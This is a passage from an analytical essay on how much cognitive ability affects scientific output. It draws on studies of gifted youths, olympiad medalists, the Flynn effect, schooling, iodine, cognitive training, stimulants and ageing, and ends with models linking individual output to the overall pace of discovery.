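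More importantly, earning a doctorate is a step into research, so 1.3 to 1.7 is an estimate of the entry effect. It includes people who went into medicine and law, and it doesn't measure how much science any of them produced.

### Mathematical and verbal profiles

Two children can have equally high total SAT scores but very different strengths. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) measured both the level and the tilt of ability in 2,409 people from the top 1%, whom they followed for more than 25 years. Level is the sum of the mathematical and verbal SAT scores, and tilt is the mathematical score minus the verbal score. A child who scores 600 in mathematics and 400 in the verbal test has a level of 1,000 and a tilt of +200, while a child with the scores reversed has the same level and a tilt of −200.

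People with higher levels of ability did more creative work of all kinds. Their tilt towards mathematics or words mattered most for the kind of work they did. Those who leaned towards mathematics were more likely to hold a patent or a university post in science, while those who leaned towards words were more likely to publish a novel or teach in the humanities.

In the one-in-10,000 group, 19% of the 221 people who met the mathematical standard had a patent by their mid-30s. Subtracting them from the full group leaves 159 people who qualified only on the verbal test, and about 8% of those had one. Part of the gap arises because the verbal-only group included more women, who held fewer patents. Among men alone, the figures are about 20% and 13%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few people.

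A treatment that raised verbal ability by one SD might therefore do much less for science than one that raised mathematical ability by the same amount, even if both raised total scores equally. It might even reduce the number of scientists, if it led some mathematically able children to become novelists instead. However, 8% of the people who qualified only on the verbal test had patents, which is eight times the share in the adult population. Most of these patent holders probably also had very good mathematical scores.

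### Points at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for school students, with up to six from each country. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their mathematical doctorates, publications and citations up to 2015. Their average score was 16, with an SD of 11.3.

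Among people from the same country and year, each extra olympiad point went with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A difference of one SD in scores therefore corresponds to about 1.3 times as many publications and 1.6 times as many citations. When the two economists grouped countries by income instead, the citation figure was 4.5% per point. Each point also went with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics.

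Only 22% of the participants took a doctorate in mathematics, and most of the rest presumably published no mathematics. Zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count before taking logs. On that measure, going from no papers to one counts as much as going from nine to 19. The 2.6% therefore combines the entry effect and the output effect.

By a rough calculation, about three quarters of the link between olympiad points and publications comes from more people entering mathematics. The logged publication measure averaged 0.43 across all participants. If people without mathematical doctorates published no mathematics, the average among the 22% with doctorates was about 1.97. One extra point raised the share with doctorates by 0.0101, which would add 0.0101 × 1.97, or 0.020, to the overall average. The observed increase was 0.026 per point. The remainder implies that, among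 people with doctorates, one SD of olympiad score multiplies publications by about 1.4.

However, an SD of olympiad scores isn't the same as an SD of intelligence in the general population. Everyone who competes is exceptional at mathematics, so differences in ability among them may be small on the IQ scale. If 11.3 olympiad points corresponded to half a population SD, the output multiplier for a full population SD would be 1.4 squared, or nearly 2. Nobody has tested enough competitors on an ordinary intelligence scale to know what 11.3 points correspond to.

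The third and sixth problems are usually the hardest, and a point on one of them was associated with about 1.8 times as large an increase in publications and citations as a point on one of the other four. This fits the idea that ability matters most on problems near the limit of what someone can do. The easy problems also don't distinguish among the best competitors, who all solve them.

Agarwal and Gaule compared gold medalists who had earned mathematics doctorates with other people who had earned theirs at the ten leading mathematics departments. The gold medalists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, but the gap in ordinary publications was much smaller. The fiftyfold figure depends on very few people, since probably fewer than ten of the 4,710 competitors won the prize. Even if it were far off, the gap in Fields Medals would still be much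 larger than the gap in publications.

### The same score in different countries

Competitors from poor countries published less than competitors from rich countries with the same olympiad score. Agarwal and Gaule put the gap at 34% for publications and 56% for citations, but they read the logarithmic differences directly as percentages, and exact conversion gives 29% and 43%. Coming from a low-income country was associated with as large a drop in output as scoring about 12 points lower, more than one SD.

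Competitors from poor countries were also about 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. They were no more likely to work in other academic subjects, and there was no clear sign that they had gone into visible industry jobs. If competitors from all the poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have published about 10% more and received about 17% more citations.

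Agarwal suggests in F&D (2025), the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that medalists from poor countries lack access to top universities and global networks. That is plausible, but his paper with Gaule allows for other explanations. Students from poor countries may train harder for the olympiad because more depends on it, so the same score would reflect less underlying ability. Some may enter mainly to win a place at a foreign university and then choose a better-paid career. The two economists couldn't separate these possibilities.

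Whatever the cause, a treatment that raised scores would add less to science where universities are poor or research jobs are scarce. The gap probably understates how much talent is wasted, since every competitor had already had enough teaching to reach the olympiad.

### Do medals cause success?

High scorers may do well partly because the medal impresses universities or gives them confidence. If so, the comparison overstates the benefit of raising everyone's ability. Comparing students just above and just below a medal cutoff can test this. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 earned a silver. Students with those two scores are almost equally good, so any large difference between their careers should come from the medal.

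Agarwal and Gaule pooled the cutoffs for gold, silver and bronze and found no detectable benefit from a better medal. The estimated effect on publications was an increase of about 1%, with a margin of error from roughly 12% fewer to 17% more. A 17% increase would be as large as the difference associated with six extra points. At the bronze cutoff alone, students just above the line were 11 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than those just below it. This is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason for it.

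The result makes it unlikely that medals explain most of the link between scores and careers. It doesn't show whether earlier advantages, such as good teachers, training camps and a place on the national team, contribute to the link, because students on both sides of a medal boundary have had them.

### Olympiads and major science prizes

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) extended this work to the science olympiads. About 1,000 students a year win a medal at one of them, but medalists later win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. Medalists win these prizes at twenty times the rate of graduates of top universities. About three in 100 gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad win a major prize.

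A November 2024 draft by Agarwal and colleagues found that medalists won 5% of the prizes, at ten times the rate of graduates from leading universities. The draft covered 126 awards in mathematics, science and engineering, with 2,125 winners between 2010 and 2023. Both estimates doubled within a year, so they must depend a good deal on which prizes and which people the researchers count.

According to the draft, the number of prizes competitors won varied greatly by olympiad subject. Former IMO competitors won 82% of all the prizes that went to olympiad competitors. They won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than former physics or informatics competitors won in any field. One former chemistry competitor won a prize, and no former biology competitor did. Mathematics competitions attract more entrants in more countries, so their medalists may be more exceptional. Discoveries in biology and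 chemistry may also depend more on laboratory skill, equipment and choosing the right organism than on anything a school competition can test.

An IMO gold medalist was about seven times as likely to win a major prize as a bronze medalist. Gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of competitors and bronze to those between the median and the top quarter, so the two groups differ on average by about 1.5 SDs of olympiad performance. That implies a multiplier of around 3.5 per SD for major prizes, compared with 1.3 for publications in the earlier data.

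Part of this contrast may be real, if great discoveries require solving problems that only the most able people can solve. But a mathematician who is only slightly better than a rival can win a prize while the rival gets nothing. The Fields Medal also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who were good at mathematics early. The 3.5 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much more science people would produce if everyone's ability rose.

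### What else an early score measures

A twelve-year-old who scores 700 on the mathematical SAT has usually spent a lot of time thinking about mathematics because she enjoys it, and her parents may have bought her books on it. Agarwal and Gaule say that their measure of talent could reflect practice, innate ability or both. If interest produces both the score and the later papers, a drug that raised the score without raising interest would lead to fewer papers than these comparisons imply. In the SMPY data, Park and his co-authors found that children with higher scores accomplished more even in fields far from mathematics. Interest in mathematics alone cannot fully explain that result, but a general love of learning could.

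Stanley also set up enrichment programmes for the children SMPY studied, because he wanted to nurture bright children and improve the odds that they would change the world (Nature, 2016). In programmes of this kind, a student can complete a whole high-school course in three weeks. No comparable group went without such help, so we can't tell how many of the patents and doctorates participants would have earned anyway. Comparisons within the study are less affected by this problem, because everyone in them had qualified for the study. But the very highest scorers may have received the most attention, and cumulative advantage could then have widened a small initial gap.

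The usual SMPY measure, whether someone has at least one patent or publication, also leaves out most of the variation in scientific output. Suppose ten of 100 engineers hold five patents each. If a treatment led ten others to patent one invention each, the share with a patent would double, but total patents would rise only from 50 to 60. If it instead led the original ten to patent twice as much and had no effect on anyone else, total patents would double but the share would stay at 10%.

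### Early stars and adult stars

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, seems to contradict all of this. Arne Güllich, a sports scientist, and three co-authors looked at research on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. They concluded that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. According to Fortune (2026), they also found that among the very best adults, those who reached the highest peaks had tended to perform less well early on.

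Their first conclusion is compatible with a strong link between early ability and later success. Olympiad medalists win 10% of major science prizes, so early stars and adult stars are mostly different people. But medalists win them at twenty times the rate of graduates from leading universities. These can both be true because so few teenagers win medals, just as most of the laureates in the Terman example could come from below his cutoff.

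The negative correlation is a stronger challenge, but its strength depends on how people got into the data. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 across everyone, and a study includes only the 10% of people with the highest sum of the two. Within that group, the correlation is about −0.33, for the same reason that ability and drive correlate negatively among students admitted on both. Selection could work this way if early success helped people join the elite through scholarships or places in good programmes. If the researchers chose people purely on their adult performance, selection would normally weaken a positive correlation without reversing it, so the negative result would be much harder to dismiss.

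The review should be applied to science with caution for other reasons too. Silicon Canals points out that the 34,839 performers come from 19 datasets with different measures, such as medals, rankings and citations, and that nobody followed them all from childhood. In an account from Purdue University, Brooke Macnamara, who co-wrote the review, also said that many early top performers continue to do well. She contrasts them with people who did well early on, but less well than the top performers.

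The review also deals mainly with performance in a particular field, which depends heavily on practice. A ten-year-old can become a junior chess champion by playing for hours every day, and an equally able child who also plays football and the violin may overtake her at 25. Few of SMPY's twelve-year-olds had spent years training for the test they took. Olympiad competitors are more like the young chess champion, and some train intensively. If broad early experience produces better scientists, as the review suggests, coaching children for competitions could raise their scores without improving their later research.

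## What happened when measured intelligence rose or fell

Twelve-year-olds with higher SAT scores went on to hold more patents and publish more papers, but nobody had raised their scores. Suppose the logarithm of a scientist's output, L, depends on her ability, z, and on the quality of her mentors, m, both in SDs:

L = bz + cm

If abler students find better mentors, so that m rises by d for each SD of ability, a researcher who compares scientists without data on their mentors will measure a slope of b + cd. A treatment that raised z by one SD without changing mentors would raise L by only b. With b = 0.2, c = 0.4 and d = 0.5, the comparison gives a multiplier of about 1.5 per SD, while the treatment would give about 1.2.

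To estimate b directly, we need cases where ability changed. Possible cases include the rise in test scores across whole populations during the 20th century, the later decline in some of them, government programs that added years of schooling or supplied iodine, experiments with training and drugs, and aging.

### The Flynn effect

In the 1980s James Flynn, a political philosopher in New Zealand, noticed that people who took both an old and a new version of an intelligence test scored higher on the old one. The older test ranked them against an earlier generation, which had done worse. The long rise in scores is now called the Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three IQ points a decade over the past century, or about 30 points (two SDs) in total. The American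 rise was also about three points a decade, but *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* mentions countries that averaged seven or eight.

Scores did not rise evenly across tests. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from 31 countries and estimated these average gains:

| Type of test | IQ points per decade |
|---|---|
| Fluid (solving unfamiliar problems) | 4.1 |
| Spatial | 3.0 |
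| Full test batteries | 2.8 |
| Crystallised (knowledge and vocabulary) | 2.1 |

Gains can differ much more between individual tests. Flynn estimated that American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on a test that asks how two things are alike, but only two to four points on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge.

Flynn didn't take the two-SD rise at face value. Doing so would imply that the average person in 1900 would score 70 today, which is low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. He thought people had learned to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, because schools and modern jobs demanded it. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have answered that you use one to hunt the other, whereas the answer that earns full marks on the test is "both are mammals".

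### Did later generations have more g?

Psychologists can check whether a rise in scores reflects a rise in the ability behind them. They start from Spearman's formula, with an intercept added:

score on a subtest = intercept + (loading × ability) + a specific part

Measurement invariance requires the intercepts and loadings to be the same for both generations, in which case every subtest's average should rise by its loading times the gain in ability. With loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.6 for matrix puzzles, a gain of half an SD in ability should raise vocabulary by 0.40 SD and matrices by 0.30 SD. If vocabulary instead rose by 0.1 SD and matrices by 0.9 SD, no single gain in ability would fit. The intercept for matrices must have risen, so a young person would score higher on that subtest than an equally able person from the older generation.

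Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, ran this check on five tests. They analysed new Dutch data on an adult Wechsler test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993), and re-analysed two sets of results published by other researchers. Invariance between generations clearly did not hold. They found uniform bias in only some subtests, where people from one generation scored higher than equally able people from the other, by the same amount at every level of ability.

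This is strong evidence that the rise was not entirely a gain in g. There could still be a smaller real gain, because an analyst who finds bias in three subtests can look for a gain in the others. The biased part may also have some value, since people who got better at matrix puzzles did improve at something. How much science benefits depends on how widely they can use that skill.

If g rose, scores should have risen most on the subtests with the highest g loadings. In 2013 Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier combined studies that tested this and found a correlation of −0.38 between a subtest's g loading and its gain, so gains tended to be larger on subtests that load less on g. The method is crude, since a battery has only ten or so subtests and the result depends on which ones it includes. Matrix puzzles don't fit the pattern, since they load heavily on g but are among the tests on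 which scores rose most.

Flynn replied that abilities that correlate across people need not change together over time. Good sprinters tend to be good long jumpers, but if a generation of athletes took up sprinting and neglected the long jump, only their sprint times would improve. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* reports a recent example among older Europeans between 2005 and 2022. This result is awkward for process overlap theory, which predicts that better executive processes should help with most kinds of test.

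### Falling scores, and what brothers reveal

Scores have since fallen in several countries. The Danish study cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Danish conscripts' scores stagnated in the 1990s and then declined, and that Finnish conscripts' scores rose until 1997 and then fell.

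Some researchers attributed the fall in scores to genes. They argued that less able parents had been having more children, and that improvements in schooling and food had hidden the effect until those improvements stopped. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using scores for most Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. A genetic decline would appear between families but not between full brothers, because older and younger brothers inherit their genes from the same parents.

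Average scores rose until the 1975 birth cohort and then fell, and the same rise, turning point and fall appeared between brothers. Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, a plain-language account, that the economists' first method found a much smaller decline within families than between them. The two trends matched only after the economists allowed for regression to the mean, changes over time in the gap between first and second sons, and a growing number of men without scores, whose brothers tended to score low. These adjustments are sensible, and the first method already showed both the rise and the fall. The economists also found no sign that low-scoring men had more children, and if anything they had fewer.

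In American data, by contrast, the Flynn effect appears to arise mainly between families. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* cites several papers that found this pattern in the school-type tests children took in a long-running national survey. But families could differ in environment as well as genes, so this doesn't revive the genetic explanation.

Test scores fell in Norway, but it is less clear whether general intelligence did. The armed forces have given every cohort the same tests of figure matrices, words and mathematical reasoning since 1954. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) traced the decline mainly to the word and number tests and found that it reflected specific abilities rather than the general factor, g. They also reject the claim that g drove the earlier rise. Some words on a test from 1954 are now old-fashioned,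 and people who grew up with calculators do less arithmetic in their heads. For these reasons, a young engineer today could score several points lower than one from an earlier cohort without being any worse at engineering.

The Norwegian work shows that something in the environment can shift test scores by several points within a generation, even among brothers. If the economists had also linked the scores to patents, as Aghion and colleagues did when they compared brothers in Finland, they could have tested whether men born at the peak invented more than their older and younger brothers.

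### The missing flood of discovery

Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on a matrix test between 1952 and 1982. On a normal curve, a 20-point gain would raise the share of people with an IQ above 150 on the old norms from one in 2,300 to one in 44, a more than fiftyfold increase. Flynn wrote in 1987 that the Netherlands should therefore be enjoying a conspicuous cultural renaissance. He looked for reports of one, found none, and concluded that the tests measured something only weakly connected to intelligence.

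People now use the same observation to argue instead that greater intelligence adds little to science. The two conclusions compete, because the less real the gain was, the less we can learn from its consequences about the value of a real one. Given the invariance results, the real gain in anything resembling g was probably well short of two SDs, but nobody knows by how much.

The argument also assumes that the whole curve moved. In Denmark, Thomas Teasdale and David Owen found that the gains from the 1950s to the 1980s came particularly among low scorers, perhaps because Danish schools concentrated on them. That makes an enormous difference at the top. Suppose a population gains ten points on average:

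| | Share above old IQ 130 | Share above old IQ 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Everyone gains ten points | 9.1% | 0.98% |
| Mean rises ten points, SD shrinks from 15 to 12 | 4.8% | 0.18% |

If everyone gains ten points, seven times as many people score above 145. If the average rises by ten points but the standard deviation shrinks from 15 to 12, the number above 145 grows by only about a third. A country's average could therefore rise ten points with hardly any new candidates for great discoveries.

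The surge in science that might be expected from rising intelligence scores may have happened. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the number of scientific publications has grown by about 4.1% a year over the long run. At that rate, output rises about 55-fold in a century. American universities awarded fewer than 400 doctorates in 1900 and about 41,000 in 1999.

Most of this growth had causes other than rising test scores. Governments and companies began paying for research on a large scale, universities multiplied, and women entered them. But growth this large would easily hide the effect of a rise in ability. If each SD of real gain multiplied a researcher's output by 1.5, two SDs would multiply it by 2.25. That would add 0.8% a year, a fifth of the growth in publications. If only half an SD was real, it would add 0.2% a year. Wars, new journals and changing publication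 habits would obscure either contribution. Problems may also have become harder as the easier ones were solved, which would hide a gain further.

We would need to compare the actual 20th century with one in which research funding grew just as much but test scores stayed at their 1900 level, and no such century exists. Without the rise in scores, universities might have been unable to fill all their new posts with capable people, or they might have managed with the people they had. The records of bright American children are consistent with both possibilities. The share of men from the top 1% who earned doctorates hardly changed between Terman's generation and the 1970s, so much of the growth in doctorates must have come from women and from people lower down the ranking. Those newcomers may have been as able, in absolute terms, as the top 1% of 1920, or universities may have lowered their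 standards.

So the argument works only against the view that both the rise was a true two-SD gain in g across the whole range and discoveries depend steeply on the number of people above some very high threshold. It does little to weaken the view that a real SD of ability multiplies a scientist's output by 1.3 or 1.5.

### Years of schooling

Schooling is the best-supported deliberate way to raise intelligence test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants. All the studies used a method to separate the effect of school from the tendency of abler children to stay in school longer.

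| Design | Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Prior intelligence | People with similar early scores who then had more or less education | 1.2 |
| Policy change | People before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| School-entry cutoff | Children of nearly the same age in adjacent school years | 5.2 |

The highest figure is the least useful for estimating gains in adults, because the children took the tests at about age ten and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether the advantage lasted. In this design, scores also rose much more on tests of things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8 points).

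The lowest figure may be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* identifies a weakness in studies that adjust for an earlier score. No test is perfectly reliable, so two students with the same early score often differ in real ability, and the abler one is more likely to go to university. If education had no effect on ability, ability and years of education correlated at 0.5, and the early test had a reliability of 0.8, the adjusted comparison would still show a gain of 0.125 SD of ability for each SD of education. If an SD of education is two and a half years, that is a spurious 0.75 points a year, more than half of the 1.2 in the table.

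The policy studies are the most convincing. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different districts made the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 conscripts that estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year. But these reforms affect only students who would otherwise have left as early as the law allowed, and few future scientists are among them. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous test of whether the benefit shrinks with more years of education, so the effect of a fifth year of doctoral study on IQ is unknown.

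Genetic data give some support to the idea that schooling raises intelligence. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used Mendelian randomisation, which treats the genetic variants that children inherit as a natural experiment. Variants associated with more schooling were associated with higher intelligence, by about 2.4 points per year of school. The paper also found an effect of similar size from intelligence to schooling. The method assumes that the variants linked to schooling affect intelligence only through schooling. This is doubtful, because some of them probably keep children in school by making them better at schoolwork.

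Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged nine to eleven and gave each a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic associations with cognitive ability. Schooling helped children with high and low scores about equally. That is mildly encouraging for efforts to raise ability at the top, where the Danish gains were weakest.

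Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether schooling raises g, because most studies reported only scores on separate tests. The earlier paper that described the Norwegian reform examined this directly in about 1,100 Scots who took a test at 11 and ten more at 70. Education was associated with better scores on particular skills, with no sign of an effect through g. In Spearman's terms, education seems to have improved the abilities specific to individual tests, though the data are observational. An education that improved ten or fifteen useful skills could still help a scientist a lot without raising g.

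More troubling, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob acknowledge that they knew of no study testing whether the extra IQ points themselves improve people's later lives. Longer schooling improves health, for example, but it could do so through income or habits.

The nearest thing to evidence on research output has the same gap. In a 2016 paper, Otto Toivanen and Lotta Väänänen compared Finns who grew up near a technical university with those who grew up further away. Living closer made people more likely to study engineering, and studying engineering made them more likely to patent. They calculated that three new technical universities had raised the number of US patents by Finnish inventors by about 20%. This is a causal effect of education on something close to scientific output, but presumably it came mostly from teaching people engineering and only in small part from any rise in their general ability.

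### Iodine

A fetus that gets too little iodine can suffer lasting brain damage. American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924, and iodized salt spread quickly. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared men born before and after that date, in places with little iodine in the soil and water and in places with plenty. Because they didn't have individual test scores for the later cohorts, they inferred differences in scores from the share of recruits who went to the Air Forces in the Second World War, where the army sent higher-scoring men.

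"The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency" estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the US population. Averaged over the country, that is roughly a decade's worth of the Flynn effect, the long-term rise in IQ scores. The paper inferred the gain from how the army assigned recruits in the Second World War, when those with higher test scores were more likely to be sent to the Air Forces. The estimate therefore depends on how closely the army followed the scores, and it is less certain than a gain measured by testing would be. There is little doubt, though, that correcting a severe deficiency helps.

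Other economists, led by Achyuta Adhvaryu, later found that people exposed to iodised salt before birth had higher incomes, with the early benefits mainly among young women. Iodine plausibly raised incomes by improving the brain, which would be a benefit beyond test scores, but income isn't a measure of scientific output. Preventing a deficiency moves people towards the ordinary range, and few of those who gained 15 points would have been close to a research career. Extra iodine also doesn't help scientists who already get enough.

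### Working-memory training

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and people who are good at it tend to reason well. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practising a working memory task could raise fluid intelligence. Their volunteers watched a moving square while listening to letters, and had to say when the square's position or the letter matched the one from a few steps earlier. After up to 19 days of practice, they did better on matrix puzzles than people who had not practised.

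The result attracted a lot of interest but did not hold up. People who know they have been training may try harder on the second test, so Thomas Redick and colleagues gave one group working-memory training and another group a different demanding task. After 20 sessions, the first group was much better at the training task but no better at tests of intelligence. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications and found the same pattern. Training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but it had no convincing benefit for reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also trained on something.

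Working memory and reasoning are strongly correlated, but many experimenters have improved performance on one without changing the other. This is the clearest case in this literature where a correlation across people fails to predict the effect of changing one of the traits. Van der Maas and colleagues had warned of this in 2006.

### Stimulants

Drugs allow cleaner experiments, because the same volunteer can take a drug one day and a placebo another. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke and colleagues (2017) gave 39 male chess players methylphenidate (Ritalin), modafinil (a drug that keeps people awake), caffeine and a placebo on different days. Each day, every player had twenty 15-minute games against a chess program set to his own strength.

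Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved results. All three made players think longer, and the players lost more games on time. In the 2,876 games not lost on time, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. A press release from ECNP, *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), put the benefit at about five percentage points, roughly the advantage of always playing white. For one player, that might mean rising from 5,000th in the world to 3,500th.

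But the drugs affected which games were left out. Imagine a player who wins 50 games out of 100 with or without a drug. On the placebo he loses four on time, so he wins 50 of the other 96, or 52%. On the drug he loses eight on time and wins 50 of the other 92, or 54%. The drug didn't help him, yet leaving out the games lost on time produces nearly half of the reported benefit. The researchers also got a positive result when they kept every game and adjusted for its length, but the drugs affected the length too.

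A fairer test would give the players as much time as they wanted. Scientists rarely work against a 15-minute clock, so slower, deeper thinking, if it does help, might be useful in research. The lead investigators say that others need to replicate the result first (Mainz University Medical Center, *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess*).

Later experiments found little benefit. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* reports a randomised trial of the same three substances, in which the few benefits were small and confined to particular kinds of task. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, modafinil or dextroamphetamine, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. No quick rule finds the best set, so the task is a little more like research than most laboratory tests are.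 On the drugs, people spent more time and tried more combinations, but found worse solutions than they did on the placebo.

Playing chess and solving packing problems are intellectual work with scorable results, but none of these trials measured papers, proofs or discoveries, and a day on a drug is too short to affect those. The trials also didn't test whether stimulants help people keep working when tired or bored, which is what many users want from them. A drug that gave a scientist two more good hours a day might raise her output considerably without changing her intelligence.

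### Ageing scientists

Ageing is a natural experiment in which some measured abilities fall. In 2004 the psychologist Timothy Salthouse reported that on tests of reasoning, memory and speed, the average person in their early twenties scored near the 75th percentile of all adults, and the average person in their early seventies near the 20th, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. But vocabulary keeps growing until late middle age.

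If the decline is steady, someone loses about 0.6 SD of reasoning between 25 and 45. If each SD multiplies output by 1.5 and nothing else changes, a scientist should produce 22% less at 45 than at 25.

Benjamin Jones, E. J. Reedy and Bruce Weinberg concluded in a 2014 review that great scientific work typically peaks in middle age. The peak has also moved later. Jones and Weinberg found in 2011 that people under 40 did about two thirds of the Nobel Prize-winning work before 1905. By the end of the twentieth century, physicists were on average 48 when they did their prize-winning work.

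Part of the measured decline in reasoning with age may not be real. Salthouse compared people of different ages at one time, and a 72-year-old was born fifty years before a 22-year-old. At three IQ points a decade, the Flynn effect alone could account for 15 of the roughly 22 points between them. Researchers who test the same people repeatedly tend to find that reasoning holds up until around 60. Salthouse replies that people remember the tests and get better with practice, which hides an early decline. Both are probably partly right, and the drop between 25 and 45 may well be smaller than 0.6 SD.

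Accumulated knowledge can easily outweigh even a real decline in intelligence. A 25-year-old physicist has only just learned what others already know, and she has to spend longer learning it than her predecessors did. Jones gives this longer training as the main reason scientists now do great work at older ages. Physics in the 1920s was an exception because quantum mechanics made much of the older physicists' knowledge less useful. In 1923, the share of prize-winning physics done by people aged 30 or under peaked at 31%.

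By 45 a successful scientist also has a laboratory, grants and students. Many of her papers depend on the reasoning of people in their twenties, so her publication count is a poor measure of her own reasoning. Scientists whose work went badly have often left by then, which makes older scientists look better as a group. Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper can come anywhere in her sequence of papers, which is consistent with these effects. If declining reasoning lowered the quality of each paper, something else made up for it.

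The productivity of 45-year-olds therefore does not show that reasoning hardly matters. Suppose a scientist publishes 1.5 times as much at 45 as at 25, although weaker reasoning has cut her output by 22%. Her knowledge, staff and reputation must then have nearly doubled her output. If she regained the reasoning she had at 25 and kept everything else, her output would rise by another 28%. The multiplier of 1.5 is an assumption, and a record of her papers by age cannot confirm or refute this calculation.

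## From one scientist's output to the pace of science

If every scientist produced 2% more, science as a whole might speed up by less than 2%, because some of the extra work would duplicate what colleagues were about to find and some would have to wait for experiments. Or it might speed up by more than 2%, if more capable scientists solved problems that were holding up everyone else.

### Bostrom's 1% estimate

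Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, imagined a cheap and completely safe drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by 1%. A person taking it would hardly notice. But he wrote that if all 10 million of the world's scientists benefited, science would speed up about as much as if 100,000 more scientists had joined. 80,000 Hours' *3 Ways to Advance Science*, a later version of the same piece, says "at least" as much and adds that the effect is probably much greater.

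The estimate assumes that cognitive performance has a true zero, so that 1% of it is a definite amount. It also assumes that a scientist's output rises in proportion to her performance, and that science speeds up in proportion to the total output of all scientists.

IQ has no true zero, so the calculation works better with one IQ point than with 1%. If each SD multiplies output by 1.3, one point multiplies it by

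1.3^(1/15) ≈ 1.018

Each scientist would then produce about 1.8% more, so 10 million of them would add the same output as 180,000 more average scientists. A multiplier of 1.2 gives about 120,000, and 1.5 gives about 270,000. Bostrom's figure is about the right size if raising a person's ability affects output as much as an equal difference in ability between people, which nobody has shown.

The stronger claim in the later version could also be right, because Bostrom wrote about performance rather than IQ. If the drug raised a scientist's chance of clearing each of Shockley's eight hurdles by 1%, she would publish 8.3% more.

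### The idea production function

Economists who study growth describe the pace of discovery with an idea production function. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use a simple one, and their appendix gives a more general form:

Ȧ = χ × A^φ × Z^λ

A is the stock of ideas discovered so far, and Ȧ is the rate at which researchers find new ones. Z is the effective research input, the number of researchers times their average research ability. χ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is above zero, old ideas help researchers find new ones. If it is below zero, new discoveries get harder because researchers have already made the easy ones.

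The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling Z doubles the rate of new ideas. If λ is 0.75, doubling Z multiplies the rate by only about 1.7 (2^0.75), and Bostrom's 1% becomes 0.75%. His comparison still holds because 100,000 average newcomers would also raise Z by 1% and duplicate one another's work in the same way.

How long a speed-up lasts depends on φ. The economist Paul Romer set it at 1 in 1990, which makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to the number of researchers, so a gain in ability would raise growth permanently. Charles Jones argued in 1995 that φ must be below 1, because the United States had greatly increased its research without growing faster. In that case, a single improvement in ability speeds up discovery for a while, then growth returns to its old rate, leaving a larger stock of ideas.

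The eventual size of that stock depends heavily on φ. If λ is 0.75 and Z doubles once, the stock eventually becomes 2.8 times as large as it would otherwise have been when φ is 0.5, but only 1.2 times as large when φ is −2. Economists usually measure A by the productivity of an industry or a whole economy, so these figures don't translate directly into papers or discoveries.

### Simultaneous discovery

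Scientists have long made the same discoveries independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In such cases, others would have reached the result later without the first discoverer.

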